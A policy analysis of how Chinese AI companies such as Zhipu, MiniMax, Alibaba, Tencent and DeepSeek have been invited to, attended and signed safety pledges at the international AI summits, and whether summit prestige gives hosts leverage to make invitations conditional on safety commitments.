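# Summit invitations and international standing for Chinese AI companies

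## AI summits, their guest lists and the safety commitments companies sign

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings about artificial intelligence. Britain convened the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. Later summits were held in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the next one, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). Presidents and ministers attend, along with executives of the companies that build the most capable AI models, because those companies know things about the models that governments do not.

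A few Chinese companies have been guests at AI summits, and a few have signed a pledge, launched at Seoul, to manage severe risks from their models. A place at a summit may bring a Chinese company standing (recognition abroad as a serious participant in AI governance) and some time with foreign officials. Do Chinese companies value these benefits enough that the host, meaning the government that convenes a summit and controls its guest list, could reserve places for those that make safety promises and keep them?

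### From safety to impact

The British government limited the Bletchley summit to the safety of foundation models at the research frontier. Foundation models are general-purpose systems that people adapt to many uses. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called this scope precise. Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit, expected around 100 attendees, as UKTN reported in *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). The government afterwards put the number at about 150. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) had promised places to a small number of countries, companies, academics and civil society groups that had "already done thinking in this area", a criterion loose enough to let the host choose almost anyone.

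The British government chose to invite China to the Bletchley summit. Some outside experts had argued for this beforehand. According to *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, they reasoned that China would probably have no part in the OECD and G7 discussions, so the summit might be a rare chance to bring it into global AI governance. Twenty-eight governments signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration, which *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes as the first major international declaration on AI safety signed by both the United States and China.

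The summit agenda was already widening at Seoul, which is remembered for the company pledge. Leaders met by video to discuss innovation and inclusivity as well as the Bletchley promises, and ministers discussed sustainability alongside safety. France went much further, renaming the event the AI Action Summit and adding tracks on subjects such as the future of work and culture. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo that drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) warned that a wider scope could shift attention from the few developers of advanced AI to a much larger group of technology companies, and draw the summits into older disputes such as the regulation of social media.

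The Indian government expected more than 500 AI leaders, more than 20 heads of state and government and about 60 ministers at the New Delhi summit, according to PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February*. One of the seven working groups covered "Safe and Trusted AI". Eighty-eight countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted a non-binding declaration on inclusive AI development, and the Indian electronics minister spoke of over $200 billion in expected investment. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that some policymakers traced the shift from governance to commerce to the Paris summit, and that the week often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. Companies at New Delhi signed the Frontier AI Impact Commitments, promising to publish anonymised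 data on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in under-represented languages. Both commitments are useful, but neither concerns severe risk. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, complained to Nolan that attendees had urgently discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors, but that the official outcome omitted both.

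So a host that tied invitations to safety would be reviving the purpose of the first two summits, which the last two moved away from. The Geneva summit leaves some room for this. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists safe and responsible use as one of two priorities.

A host could set conditions on invitations, since no treaty establishes the summits and nobody holds membership. *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) found that the series still ran on informal structures, with an ad hoc secretariat and agendas driven by each host. The original memo had set out four ways of choosing participants: the host decides; fixed criteria decide; a core group attends by right and the host adds guests; or every country may come. It recommended a core track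 on advanced AI, with China among the likely members and the leading AI companies present, perhaps as observers. Governments have not adopted that scheme, and the host still decides who attends. The next host can therefore drop any condition without asking anyone.

### Four ways of taking part

People say that a company or a country "was at" a summit, and the phrase covers four different things.

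A summit's host chooses which countries to invite, and each invited government chooses its delegates. What the delegates sign commits the state and has no direct bearing on its companies. In Seoul, the Chinese company Zhipu signed the company pledge on the first day. On the second, 27 nations and the European Union agreed a ministerial statement on severe risks, but the law firm Freshfields noted that China was not one of them. In New Delhi, China endorsed the declaration, while the company pledge signatories named in The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* are American, Canadian and Indian.

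A company's seat is an invitation to a session where it can speak or negotiate, and only the host can grant one. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists forty industry entries, including Alibaba and Tencent, but being listed did not guarantee a seat at every session. The first day at Bletchley had round tables of officials, executives and researchers. On the second, the British prime minister convened a smaller group of governments, companies and experts to discuss next steps. The New Delhi summit also divided its sessions. The leaders' plenary was for heads of state, ministers and multilateral institutions, while chief executives joined India's prime minister at a separate round table late the same afternoon to discuss investment, research collaboration, supply chains and deployment. Executives could speak to the government there, but not about the wording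 of the declaration.

Exhibition stands and side events are much easier to get than a seat in the closed session. The New Delhi expo filled more than 70,000 square metres, and the Indian government kept it open to the public for an extra day, according to the Press Information Bureau (2026). ETV Bharat's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* explained that anyone could apply to attend by uploading a photograph and some personal details to a website or an app. Whoever runs a pavilion or side event largely decides who appears in it, and that may not be the summit's host. For example, the trade association digitalswitzerland announced in *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* that it is planning a large side event in Geneva. Withholding a seat in the closed session would therefore not, by itself, stop a company from renting a stand, holding a reception and truthfully telling its customers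 that it was at the summit.

The last of the four is a signature on a company pledge. The sponsoring governments settle the text and publish the names, but the company decides whether to sign and can do so without attending the summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that the British government added organisations to the Seoul list on 7 February 2025, nearly nine months after the Seoul meeting and three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, noted that several of them were Chinese.

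A conditional invitation would be offered only to companies that have signed stated safety commitments or can show that they have kept them. This would link invitations to commitments. At present, the host decides whom to invite and the company decides whether to sign, and neither decision depends on the other.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

The most natural pledge for a host to use would be the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at the start, and the British government emphasized their geographic spread in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a public archive of AI policy documents, has only eight numbered paragraphs and some definitions.

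The commitments mainly set out a procedure. A signatory assesses the severe risks that a model poses before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds, which are levels of risk it would consider intolerable unless reduced. A threshold might be a capability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, or an estimate of the likelihood of harm. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. It then states how it will keep a model below them, including how it will secure unreleased model weights (the trained parameters, which let anyone who obtains them run the model), and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. If no safeguard is enough, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

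Companies were to publish all this in a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework makes the pledge usable as a condition, because outsiders can check whether the document exists and read it. In the remaining paragraphs, which cover accountability, each company promises to assign staff and resources to the work, report publicly on how it is carrying out its promises, and explain what part outsiders play in checking.

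The commitments have several weak points. A company may withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. It should still share those details with "trusted actors", such as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. For Zhipu, that is the Chinese government. Swiss or Emirati officials have no clear claim to see anything that Zhipu has not published. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, if they publicly announce the change and give reasons.

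The commitments are voluntary and include no penalties, no body to judge compliance and no procedure for taking a company off the list. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge but said regulation would have to accompany it. A Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* already supported his view. Of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to give Britain's AI Safety Institute early access to their models, three had reportedly not yet done so. When the magazine asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, a spokesperson answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

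### The Chinese companies

Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019 and makes the GLM family of models. It was the only company from mainland China among the sixteen original signatories of the safety commitments. MiniMax, a Shanghai company with Alibaba and Tencent among its investors, makes language models and a popular video generator. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former Google executive, founded the start-up 01.AI in Beijing in 2023. It first trained its own large models but now focuses mainly on business applications.

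DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, is an offshoot of a hedge fund. It became famous in January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, when it released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. Moonshot, another Beijing start-up from 2023, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba and Tencent, by contrast, are two of China's largest internet companies. Alibaba, whose main businesses are online shopping and cloud computing, develops the Qwen models, and Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, develops Hunyuan. AI is only one of their businesses, and companies of that size probably have other ways to meet a foreign minister besides attending a summit.

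Hosts want such companies to attend because they are close behind the leaders. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found a longer lag in hacking ability. Both comparisons leave out models that American companies have built but not released, so the full gap is probably larger. Still, Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it, and Moonshot cannot recall the copies. If American and European companies agree to hold back a dangerous capability and a Chinese company publishes it a few months later, the agreement will have done little more than delay its release by those months.

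The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, this definition excludes a model three months behind the best. A Chinese company close behind the leaders could sign, release a very capable model, and maintain that the commitments never covered it.

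## Which Chinese companies were invited, came and signed

Official lists and press reports name six Chinese companies in connection with the AI summits. Alibaba and Tencent attended, and Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul Commitments, but no company is known to have done both. DeepSeek received an invitation, but it is unclear whether it attended.

The British government published participant lists for Bletchley and Seoul, which show who was absent as well as who came. The record for Paris and New Delhi consists of news reports and newsletters, whose writers mentioned only the Chinese guests they noticed.

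### Bletchley, November 2023

Alibaba and Tencent are the only Chinese companies on the UK government's list of confirmed attendees. The list also includes the Chinese government and, under academia and civil society, the Chinese Academy of Sciences (a state research institution) and Concordia AI (a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety). Reuters reported just before the summit that representatives of Alibaba, Tencent and the academy would join Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology who led the Chinese delegation. The two companies were therefore both on the host's list and in a state delegation, and it is unclear whether the UK government chose them or the Chinese government proposed them.

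Model size seems to have mattered a good deal. According to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), executives of medium-sized listed technology companies complained that they could not get invited because the invitations went to companies with the largest AI models. The British list was broader than that, since it also includes Sony, the defence company Helsing and the trade association techUK. Still, the executives' complaint was about model size, not safety records. The British government could not have asked for the Seoul Commitments, which did not yet exist.

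British politicians were arguing about whether China should come at all. Liz Truss, the former prime minister, wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, asking him to reconsider the invitation. She wanted Britain to work with its allies and not with "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy", according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). She also wrote that "no reasonable person" would expect China to abide by what it agreed at such a summit. An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post conceded that she might well be right about this, but supported the invitation anyway as an attempt to build consensus on the risks.

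Sunak (2023) replied in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, six days before the summit opened. He acknowledged that some people wanted China excluded, but said that no serious strategy was possible without "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". Ritchie and colleagues, in their history of British AI policy, record that his team also thought an agreement without China would mean far less. Sunak discussed China and AI companies but did not mention Chinese AI companies. Truss's objection also concerned the Chinese state. Whether it applies to a promise by Tencent depends on how far Tencent can keep a promise without Beijing's support, a question the debate in London did not address.

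The British government was also in a weak position to set terms. It had kept Huawei out of the country's 5G network and called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge", so the invitation already looked inconsistent. The United States had just tightened its controls on exports of AI chips to China. Chatham House observed that Beijing had accepted but seemed to be leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute. Several G7 leaders were staying away, and Sunak needed the Chinese to attend to give the summit back some of its weight.

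The British government gave the Chinese companies that came only a marginal role on the second day. Sunak chaired a meeting of what his government called "like-minded" senior representatives. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the European Union, together with ten companies, recognised the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks. The governments also planned to share results, where safe, with countries where a model would be deployed. This was probably the most practical part of the summit for developers. The statement names Mistral and Inflection, both far smaller than Alibaba or Tencent, but neither China nor any Chinese company.

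Wu apparently attended the ministerial meeting on the second day. His ministry said so the day after the summit, though Britain had not listed him and he was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) gave several possible reasons for this. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said that it "might not be appropriate" for China to join some sessions with like-minded countries. China did not support the agreement on testing, and the ministry would not say why. Wu was also junior to the others present. These explanations are compatible, and the British government would not say which applied. No report places Alibaba or Tencent in that meeting.

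Chinese guests had a larger part on the first day, when eight round tables met. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the one on unpredictable leaps in AI capability. Ministers, scholars, a government scientist and the heads of non-profit organisations chaired the others, and no company chaired any. According to the summary of Yi Zeng's table in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), nobody can withdraw an open-access model with dangerous capabilities once it is released. Wu, at the same summit, called for AI technologies to be made publicly available on open-source terms. The two positions are difficult to reconcile. The summaries attribute no views to individual companies, so they do not show what Alibaba and Tencent thought.

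### Seoul, May 2024

CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* described the second summit as a "mini summit" that followed the same invitation list as Bletchley, with China invited only to the ministers' meeting. That description cannot be exact for companies, because the UK government's participants list for Seoul has eighteen industry entries, against forty for Bletchley. Alibaba was no longer listed, and Tencent was the only Chinese company that remained. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI were listed again.

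Comparing this list with the first sixteen signatories of the Seoul Commitments gives the best available evidence on whether signing secured a company a seat. Fourteen of the sixteen are listed as participants, all except Zhipu and the American company Inflection AI. Four of the eighteen participants had not signed: Tencent, the South Korean companies LG AI Research and SK Telecom, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that develops no models.

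The two South Korean companies signed the Seoul Corporate Pledge, which a wider group announced on the second day. It concerned cooperation with AI safety institutes and ways of identifying AI-generated content. Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development* named thirteen of the companies involved, none of them Chinese. Tencent is therefore the only company on the participants list whose name appears under neither pledge. It attended the summit, and no report suggests that the organisers treated its missing signature as a problem.

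Zhipu is not on the British participants list, but that list covers only the summit. Zhipu may have sent someone to the AI Global Forum, a second event that South Korea held in the same place on the second day. CSIS noted that most of the same people attended both. Zhipu certainly got publicity, because the UK government's press release carried a statement from Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, on the "crucial responsibility" of ensuring AI safety, alongside statements from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

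The only Chinese participant known to have addressed the ministers was Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, who represented one of ten academic and civil society organisations rather than a company. In remarks that Concordia AI later published, he asked governments to agree on red lines for the most severe risks, build a testing network covering every major centre of AI development, and prepare responses for when a model crosses a red line. He also said that one government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories in China were already testing models for threats such as cyberattacks. There is no published account of a Chinese developer describing its own tests to the ministers.

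The organisers had wanted more Chinese signatories than Zhipu. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reported that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, once they saw that the pledge would need support from China, the second country at the AI frontier. He added that the companies' absence was "not necessarily due to lack of interest". He did not name the companies, explain why they held back or describe any terms, so it is unknown whether the organisers offered a seat, publicity or anything else in return for a signature.

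One possible reason for the refusals in May is that the companies disliked the thresholds. The Seoul text depends on them, whereas the domestic pledge that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024 does not. Singer suggested that such red lines might have looked too restrictive when Beijing was trying to show that it welcomed AI. He was explaining the wording of the domestic pledge, not the refusals, but the explanation would fit both. If it does explain the refusals, the companies objected to the part of the commitments that a safety-minded host would most want to keep.

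Another possibility is that companies were waiting for a Chinese version. Singer noted that Beijing often launches a domestic initiative before joining a foreign one, as when its Global AI Governance Initiative preceded the Bletchley Declaration by two weeks. MiniMax and 01.AI followed that order, signing at home in December and abroad in February. Zhipu signed abroad first, in Seoul, seven months before the domestic pledge existed. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the Chinese government itself declined to sign the declaration at that summit. A Chinese start-up, at least, could evidently sign without waiting for Beijing to do so. Tencent had more to lose from a misjudgement, which may be why it was more careful, though nothing it has published confirms this.

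### MiniMax and 01.AI, February 2025

The British government added two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, to the online list of signatories on 7 February 2025, with very little publicity. The same update added the chipmaker Nvidia and the American start-up Magic AI. MLex asked the British technology ministry about the change but got no reply. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* called the handling unusually low-profile. Zhipu, by comparison, had appeared in an international press release nine months earlier with a statement from its chief executive.

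No source reports what MiniMax or 01.AI received for signing. If the British government offered them recognition, it delivered very little. There may have been some other inducement. The timing, so close to the Paris summit, would fit an understanding that signatories would be welcome there, but it would fit equally well with organisers wanting a longer list to present. Ten days earlier, Singer had publicly argued that more Chinese signatures in Paris would give new energy to the commitments.

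MLex reports that Tencent and companies in the Alibaba group back both MiniMax and Zhipu. Those are two of the three Chinese signatories, but Tencent and Alibaba, the two large companies that attended the Bletchley summit, did not sign themselves. The UK government's page records no change to the list of signatories after 7 February 2025, and Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on it.

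### Paris, February 2025

The French government had much less reason than the British to limit invitations. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, many times the attendance at Bletchley. The size made consensus harder, but it suited France, which was seeking investment and announced commitments of more than €109 billion. It also made an invitation less of a reward than one to Bletchley, so withholding it would have mattered less.

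China sent a far more senior official than it had sent to Bletchley fifteen months earlier. Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and one of the Communist Party's top 24 officials, came as President Xi Jinping's special representative, whereas a vice minister had gone to Bletchley. The British government, as host of that first summit, had kept the Chinese delegate out of the photograph. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that China signed the final statement this time, while the United States and Britain did not.

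Geopolitechs reported that several Chinese AI companies appeared in Paris, but it did not say in which sessions. They could have had seats in a closed meeting or given talks at a side event, so the report is weak evidence that any of them had access to ministers.

DeepSeek attracted the most attention. After the success of R1, the French organisers wanted its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to attend. A few days before the summit, Fortune (2025) reported that the Élysée, the French president's office, said there were "talks" about hosting him. Daily Sabah then wrote that Liang had been invited but that it was unclear whether he would attend. Despite its title, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng Attends AI Summit in Paris* (2025) says only that he was invited as a key guest, in recognition of his technical achievements. These reports are good evidence that Liang was invited, but they do not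 establish that he attended.

DeepSeek had signed the domestic pledge but not the Seoul Commitments when the French government invited Liang to Paris. Signing the Seoul text was therefore not a condition of the invitation, whether or not he attended.

At a side event in Paris, a group of Chinese institutions announced a new body, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up to test models. The founding members listed by Concordia AI are universities and research institutes such as Tsinghua and Peking University, state-backed laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and government-affiliated think tanks. None is a commercial developer. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua, introduced the association as a network for international dialogue, and the computer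 scientist Andrew Yao gave the main speech.

It is less certain what the association can do. It claimed the backing of the Chinese government, although no official had publicly endorsed it by the time Concordia AI wrote. Geopolitechs expected it mainly to represent China in talks with foreign safety institutes, and thought it unlikely to test models in the short term. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government supported it chiefly to take part in global discussions, while the domestic priority remained innovation and growth. If that is correct, foreign officials can discuss safety with the association without any Chinese company present, and a summit host could claim to have heard from China on the subject even if no developer attended. However, the association has no models of its own to withhold, and its answers do not bind MiniMax or DeepSeek.

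### New Delhi, February 2026

India's consul general in Shanghai announced China's participation as a sign of improving relations, after Prime Minister Narendra Modi's visit to China the previous August. Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, was to lead the delegation. NDTV's *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy* named other prominent members from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Institute of Technology, another Shanghai research institute and the China Center for Information Industry Development, a think tank, but no one from a company.

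*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) quoted a participant who said that Chinese participation had been "almost nonexistent", and attributed this to the overlap with Chinese New Year. The summit drew hundreds of thousands of people, so one guest could easily have missed a vice minister and a few institute directors, and China did endorse the final declaration. However, neither account mentions a Chinese company.

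The holiday is enough to explain a poor turnout, so New Delhi is a bad test of how much Chinese companies want to take part in summits. It does give some indication of what they would give up to attend, since the chief executives of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic travelled to India for the week, and a Chinese executive who valued the summit highly could have given up part of a holiday. No Chinese company is known to have signed the company pledge made there, but there is no report that the Indian government asked one to.

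### Seats and signatures

The table covers companies, with other Chinese participants added where they are the only ones known to have spoken.

| Summit | Chinese companies invited | Attended | Spoke | Signed a company pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Alibaba, Tencent | Alibaba, Tencent | No company known; Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired a round table | None; the statement on testing named ten companies, none Chinese |
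| Seoul, May 2024 | Tencent; Zhipu's invitation unconfirmed | Tencent; Zhipu not on the participants list | No company known; Brian Tse of Concordia AI addressed ministers | Zhipu |
| Paris, February 2025 | DeepSeek; others unnamed | Several, unnamed; DeepSeek unconfirmed | No company known; Xue Lan and Andrew Yao spoke at a side event | MiniMax and 01.AI, which joined the Seoul Commitments three days earlier |
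| New Delhi, February 2026 | None known | None known | None known | None among the named signatories |

In the table, the large companies attended but did not sign the pledge, while the start-ups signed it but are not confirmed to have attended any session. The two groups may have wanted different things. A start-up trying to become known abroad gains from appearing on a list beside OpenAI and Google, and signing a short online pledge is an easy way to get there. Alibaba and Tencent were already known abroad. With so few companies, this is only a conjecture, and the invitations may have followed company size for reasons unrelated to what the companies wanted.

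The speakers column lists almost no companies, perhaps partly because the record is incomplete. Closed sessions leave few traces, and published summaries would not mention an executive who spoke for two minutes at a round table. But every Chinese speaker named in the record is a scientist, a professor or the head of a safety organisation. Apparently, no session with a public account has yet included the people who build Chinese models speaking about them.

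No host is known to have made signing a condition of attending. Bletchley had no such pledge to sign. Tencent took part in the Seoul summit without signing, and the French government courted DeepSeek for the Paris summit although DeepSeek had not signed. No Chinese company is reported to have lost an invitation because it refused. Hosts may still have set a condition privately, since the approaches before Seoul took place out of public view and MiniMax and 01.AI signed suspiciously close to the Paris summit. If they did, they did not apply it to Tencent or DeepSeek, the two companies they had most reason to want there.

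Hosts have shut Chinese guests out of meetings, as the British government did on the second day at Bletchley. It chose participants for that session for being like-minded, so Alibaba could not have qualified by publishing a safety framework. No host has yet tried a conditional invitation, with terms that a Chinese company could meet through its own conduct.

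## What prestige at a summit is worth to a Chinese company

A conditional invitation can influence a company only if the company wants to attend. Time with foreign officials may be one reason to attend. Another is prestige, which is valuable to a business only if it makes foreign customers or investors trust the company more, attracts better recruits, or earns the company credit with officials at home.

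If prestige worked in these ways, there would be evidence of it. A buyer might ask whether a supplier had signed the Seoul Commitments, an investor might cite the signature as a reason to buy shares, or an official might praise it in a speech. Little such evidence has come to light, and the clearest comes from a company that signed rather than from anyone it hoped to impress.

### What Zhipu told investors

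The British government's press release on the first day of the Seoul summit, of which Longterm Wiki keeps a copy, named Zhipu and an Emirati institute before giving the full list of sixteen signatories. The list is alphabetical, so Zhipu, a little-known Beijing start-up, would otherwise have appeared only at the end. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, called the participation of both Chinese and American companies "particularly significant". Much of this attention probably came from the scarcity of Chinese signatories, since the next two to sign got almost none.

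Zhipu was still citing its signature nineteen months later. In the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, dated 30 December 2025, it described itself as the only Chinese AI company to have signed the commitments with international peers at the Seoul summit. It also summarised the commitments in its principles on safety and ethics. There it cited three things as evidence of its record: its signature, its inclusion in a Future of Life Institute safety index, and its models' low rates of hallucination (inventing facts).

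The claim is accurate about the summit, but an investor could easily take it to mean that no other Chinese company had signed at all. By then MiniMax had been on the British government's list for nearly eleven months. It was about to go public in Hong Kong one day after Zhipu, and the two were competing for much of the same money. Calling itself the only Chinese signatory was therefore worth more to Zhipu than calling itself one of three.

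This is decent evidence that Zhipu thought the signature would help with investors, or at least do no harm. It is weaker evidence that the signature mattered much, because a prospectus runs to hundreds of pages and companies fill the business chapter with any flattering ranking or award.

Zhipu also got this benefit without a confirmed seat at the summit. The prestige it has demonstrably used came with its signature, so a host who hopes to use invitations as a reward would have to make a seat offer something more, such as a photograph with a minister or a turn to speak.

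After its listing, Zhipu stopped mentioning summits when it explained its success. In the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* of Knowledge Atlas Technology, Zhipu's registered name, the business review and outlook cover rankings, prices, subscribers, chips and exports, but neither the Seoul Commitments nor any summit. Zhipu attributed the growth of each main product line to demand and, in almost the same words each time, to more intelligent models. The omission is not very surprising in a document about financial results, but if signing the commitments had won Zhipu a large foreign contract, this would have been an obvious place to mention it.

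It is unclear whether MiniMax has made similar use of its own signature. In its listing document, MiniMax introduced itself as "a global AI foundation model company", which suggests that it cares about its reputation abroad. The milestones it listed for 2022 to early 2024 are models, products, its first business customer and user numbers, but these all predate the signature, so they cannot show whether MiniMax has used it. A reference to Seoul would most naturally appear in the sustainability report, which takes up about thirty pages of MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

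### Whether investors cared

Zhipu lost RMB4.7 billion in 2025 on revenue of RMB724 million, so it badly needed investors, and anything that made them more willing to fund such losses would have been valuable. China Daily (2026) reported that the public part of Zhipu's Hong Kong offering was oversubscribed more than 1,159 times and that the shares rose by more than 13 per cent on their first day. Six months later Zhipu sold new shares for about US$4 billion, according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised it.

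No investor is known to have cited the Seoul Commitments. The Beijing Municipal Government's article on the listing, *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026), attributed international interest in Chinese developers to their growing role in open-source software, the performance of their models and their low costs. A city government has reason to praise a local company, but this explanation fits what Zhipu told shareholders.

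Share prices might have given a more objective measure, but neither Zhipu nor MiniMax had listed when it signed. Comparing their listings wouldn't show the effect of signing either, because both companies had signed by then. The Geneva summit in June 2027 will be a better opportunity, because both now have daily share prices that an announced invitation could move. The effect might still be hard to see, because MiniMax's stock is volatile and moves for many reasons. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) reported that the company's shares had more than quadrupled by early June 2026.

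### Foreign customers

MiniMax depends on foreign sales more than Zhipu does. In the first nine months of 2025 it earned 73.1 per cent of its revenue outside mainland China, including 24.3 per cent in Singapore and 20.4 per cent in the United States, according to iTiger's *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*. On those figures alone, MiniMax should gain the most from a good reputation abroad.

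The value of summit prestige depends largely on who a company's foreign customers are. MiniMax built its business around consumers, with products such as the Hailuo video generator and Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters. These users are unlikely to check which companies signed a pledge in Seoul. Software developers, the other large group, can try several models in an afternoon and compare prices. A bank, hospital or ministry, by contrast, has to justify its choice of supplier to other people, and its procurement staff can cite a recognised safety pledge. The best evidence that a pledge helps win such customers would be a tender or contract that asked for the Seoul Commitments, but none has come to light.

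Zhipu has the opposite pattern. It reported customers in 218 countries and regions, but stated in the notes to the same accounts that its revenue came substantially from China. Reassurance also probably would not have brought it much extra business in early 2026, because it was short of computing power. Demand still exceeded its capacity after it raised prices by 30 per cent for its programmers' subscription and 83 per cent for access to its models, and a summit invitation would not have supplied the chips it needed.

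One part of Zhipu's business could nonetheless benefit a good deal. Zhipu, under its corporate name Knowledge Atlas Technology, told shareholders that it exports "sovereign AI", meaning large-model infrastructure for a whole country. The likely buyers are governments, whose ministers attend the summits, or companies close to those governments. They would be choosing a foreign supplier for something politically sensitive, so they have reason to care whether other governments regard Zhipu as respectable. *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations*, an article on the minor trade site The Biggish, described Zhipu as turning to Southeast Asia and the Middle East with ready-built servers and presenting itself in terms of international safety standards. If that is right, a seat at the summit that the United Arab Emirates is due to host might be worth more to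 Zhipu than one in Geneva. The size of these exports is unknown, but for now they can be only a small part of its revenue.

### Recruits and officials at home

Of the ways prestige might help a company, recruitment has the least evidence. Evidence could include job advertisements that mention the commitments, or researchers who say a company's reputation for safety led them to join. Neither has turned up for Zhipu or MiniMax.

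A signature is unlikely to have a large effect on Zhipu's recruitment, judging by how the company says it finds people. In its prospectus, Zhipu emphasised its long partnership with a research group at Tsinghua University, which gives it early contact with promising students. In its annual results, it described bonuses, share awards and regular surveys of what competitors pay. It spent RMB1.36 billion on 1,094 permanent employees in 2025, or about RMB1.25 million each, including shares. A signature could still sway a Chinese researcher in London or California who worries about joining a company with a poor reputation there. That would affect only a few people, though they might be important ones.

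A good reputation with Chinese officials could be worth far more, since the state buys AI systems, finances developers and decides what they may release. China Daily wrote that Beijing increasingly regards large language models as a strategic technology comparable to semiconductors. Officials who share this view will probably reward a company first for good models.

DeepSeek's experience suggests that a Chinese company can gain prestige at home without signing a summit commitment. Singer reported that in January 2025 Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on the draft of the government's annual work report. Few honours would be more useful to a Chinese executive, and DeepSeek had signed nothing in Seoul. It had signed the domestic Chinese AI Safety Commitments the month before, but so had sixteen other companies, and Singer treated the invitation as a sign of official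 interest in advanced AI.

The domestic pledge also competes with the foreign one. A think tank under the industry ministry announced the domestic pledge, and the alliance that organised it takes guidance from the same ministry. Singer argued that an idea has more legitimacy in Chinese policy if people can trace it to Chinese roots. A company that wants to please the ministry can therefore sign the domestic pledge without signing the Seoul one. Signing the foreign pledge might earn a company additional credit when Beijing wants to show that Chinese companies are welcome abroad, but no official is known to have thanked Zhipu for doing so.

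### What the signature did not prevent

In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed in Seoul, the US government put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. American exporters need a licence to supply companies on the list with controlled goods, software or technology. The Biggish attributed the listing to alleged military ties and wrote that it limited Zhipu's expansion in the West.

The Seoul Commitments offered no defence against that charge, because a company could keep every promise in them while working for an army. The recognition also came from the British and South Korean governments, and the US government had no obligation to respect it. Still, the episode suggests that the prestige was worth little compared with what Zhipu lost. The company gained a mention in a press release and a line for its prospectus, then lost easy access to American technology in a business that depends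 on advanced chips.

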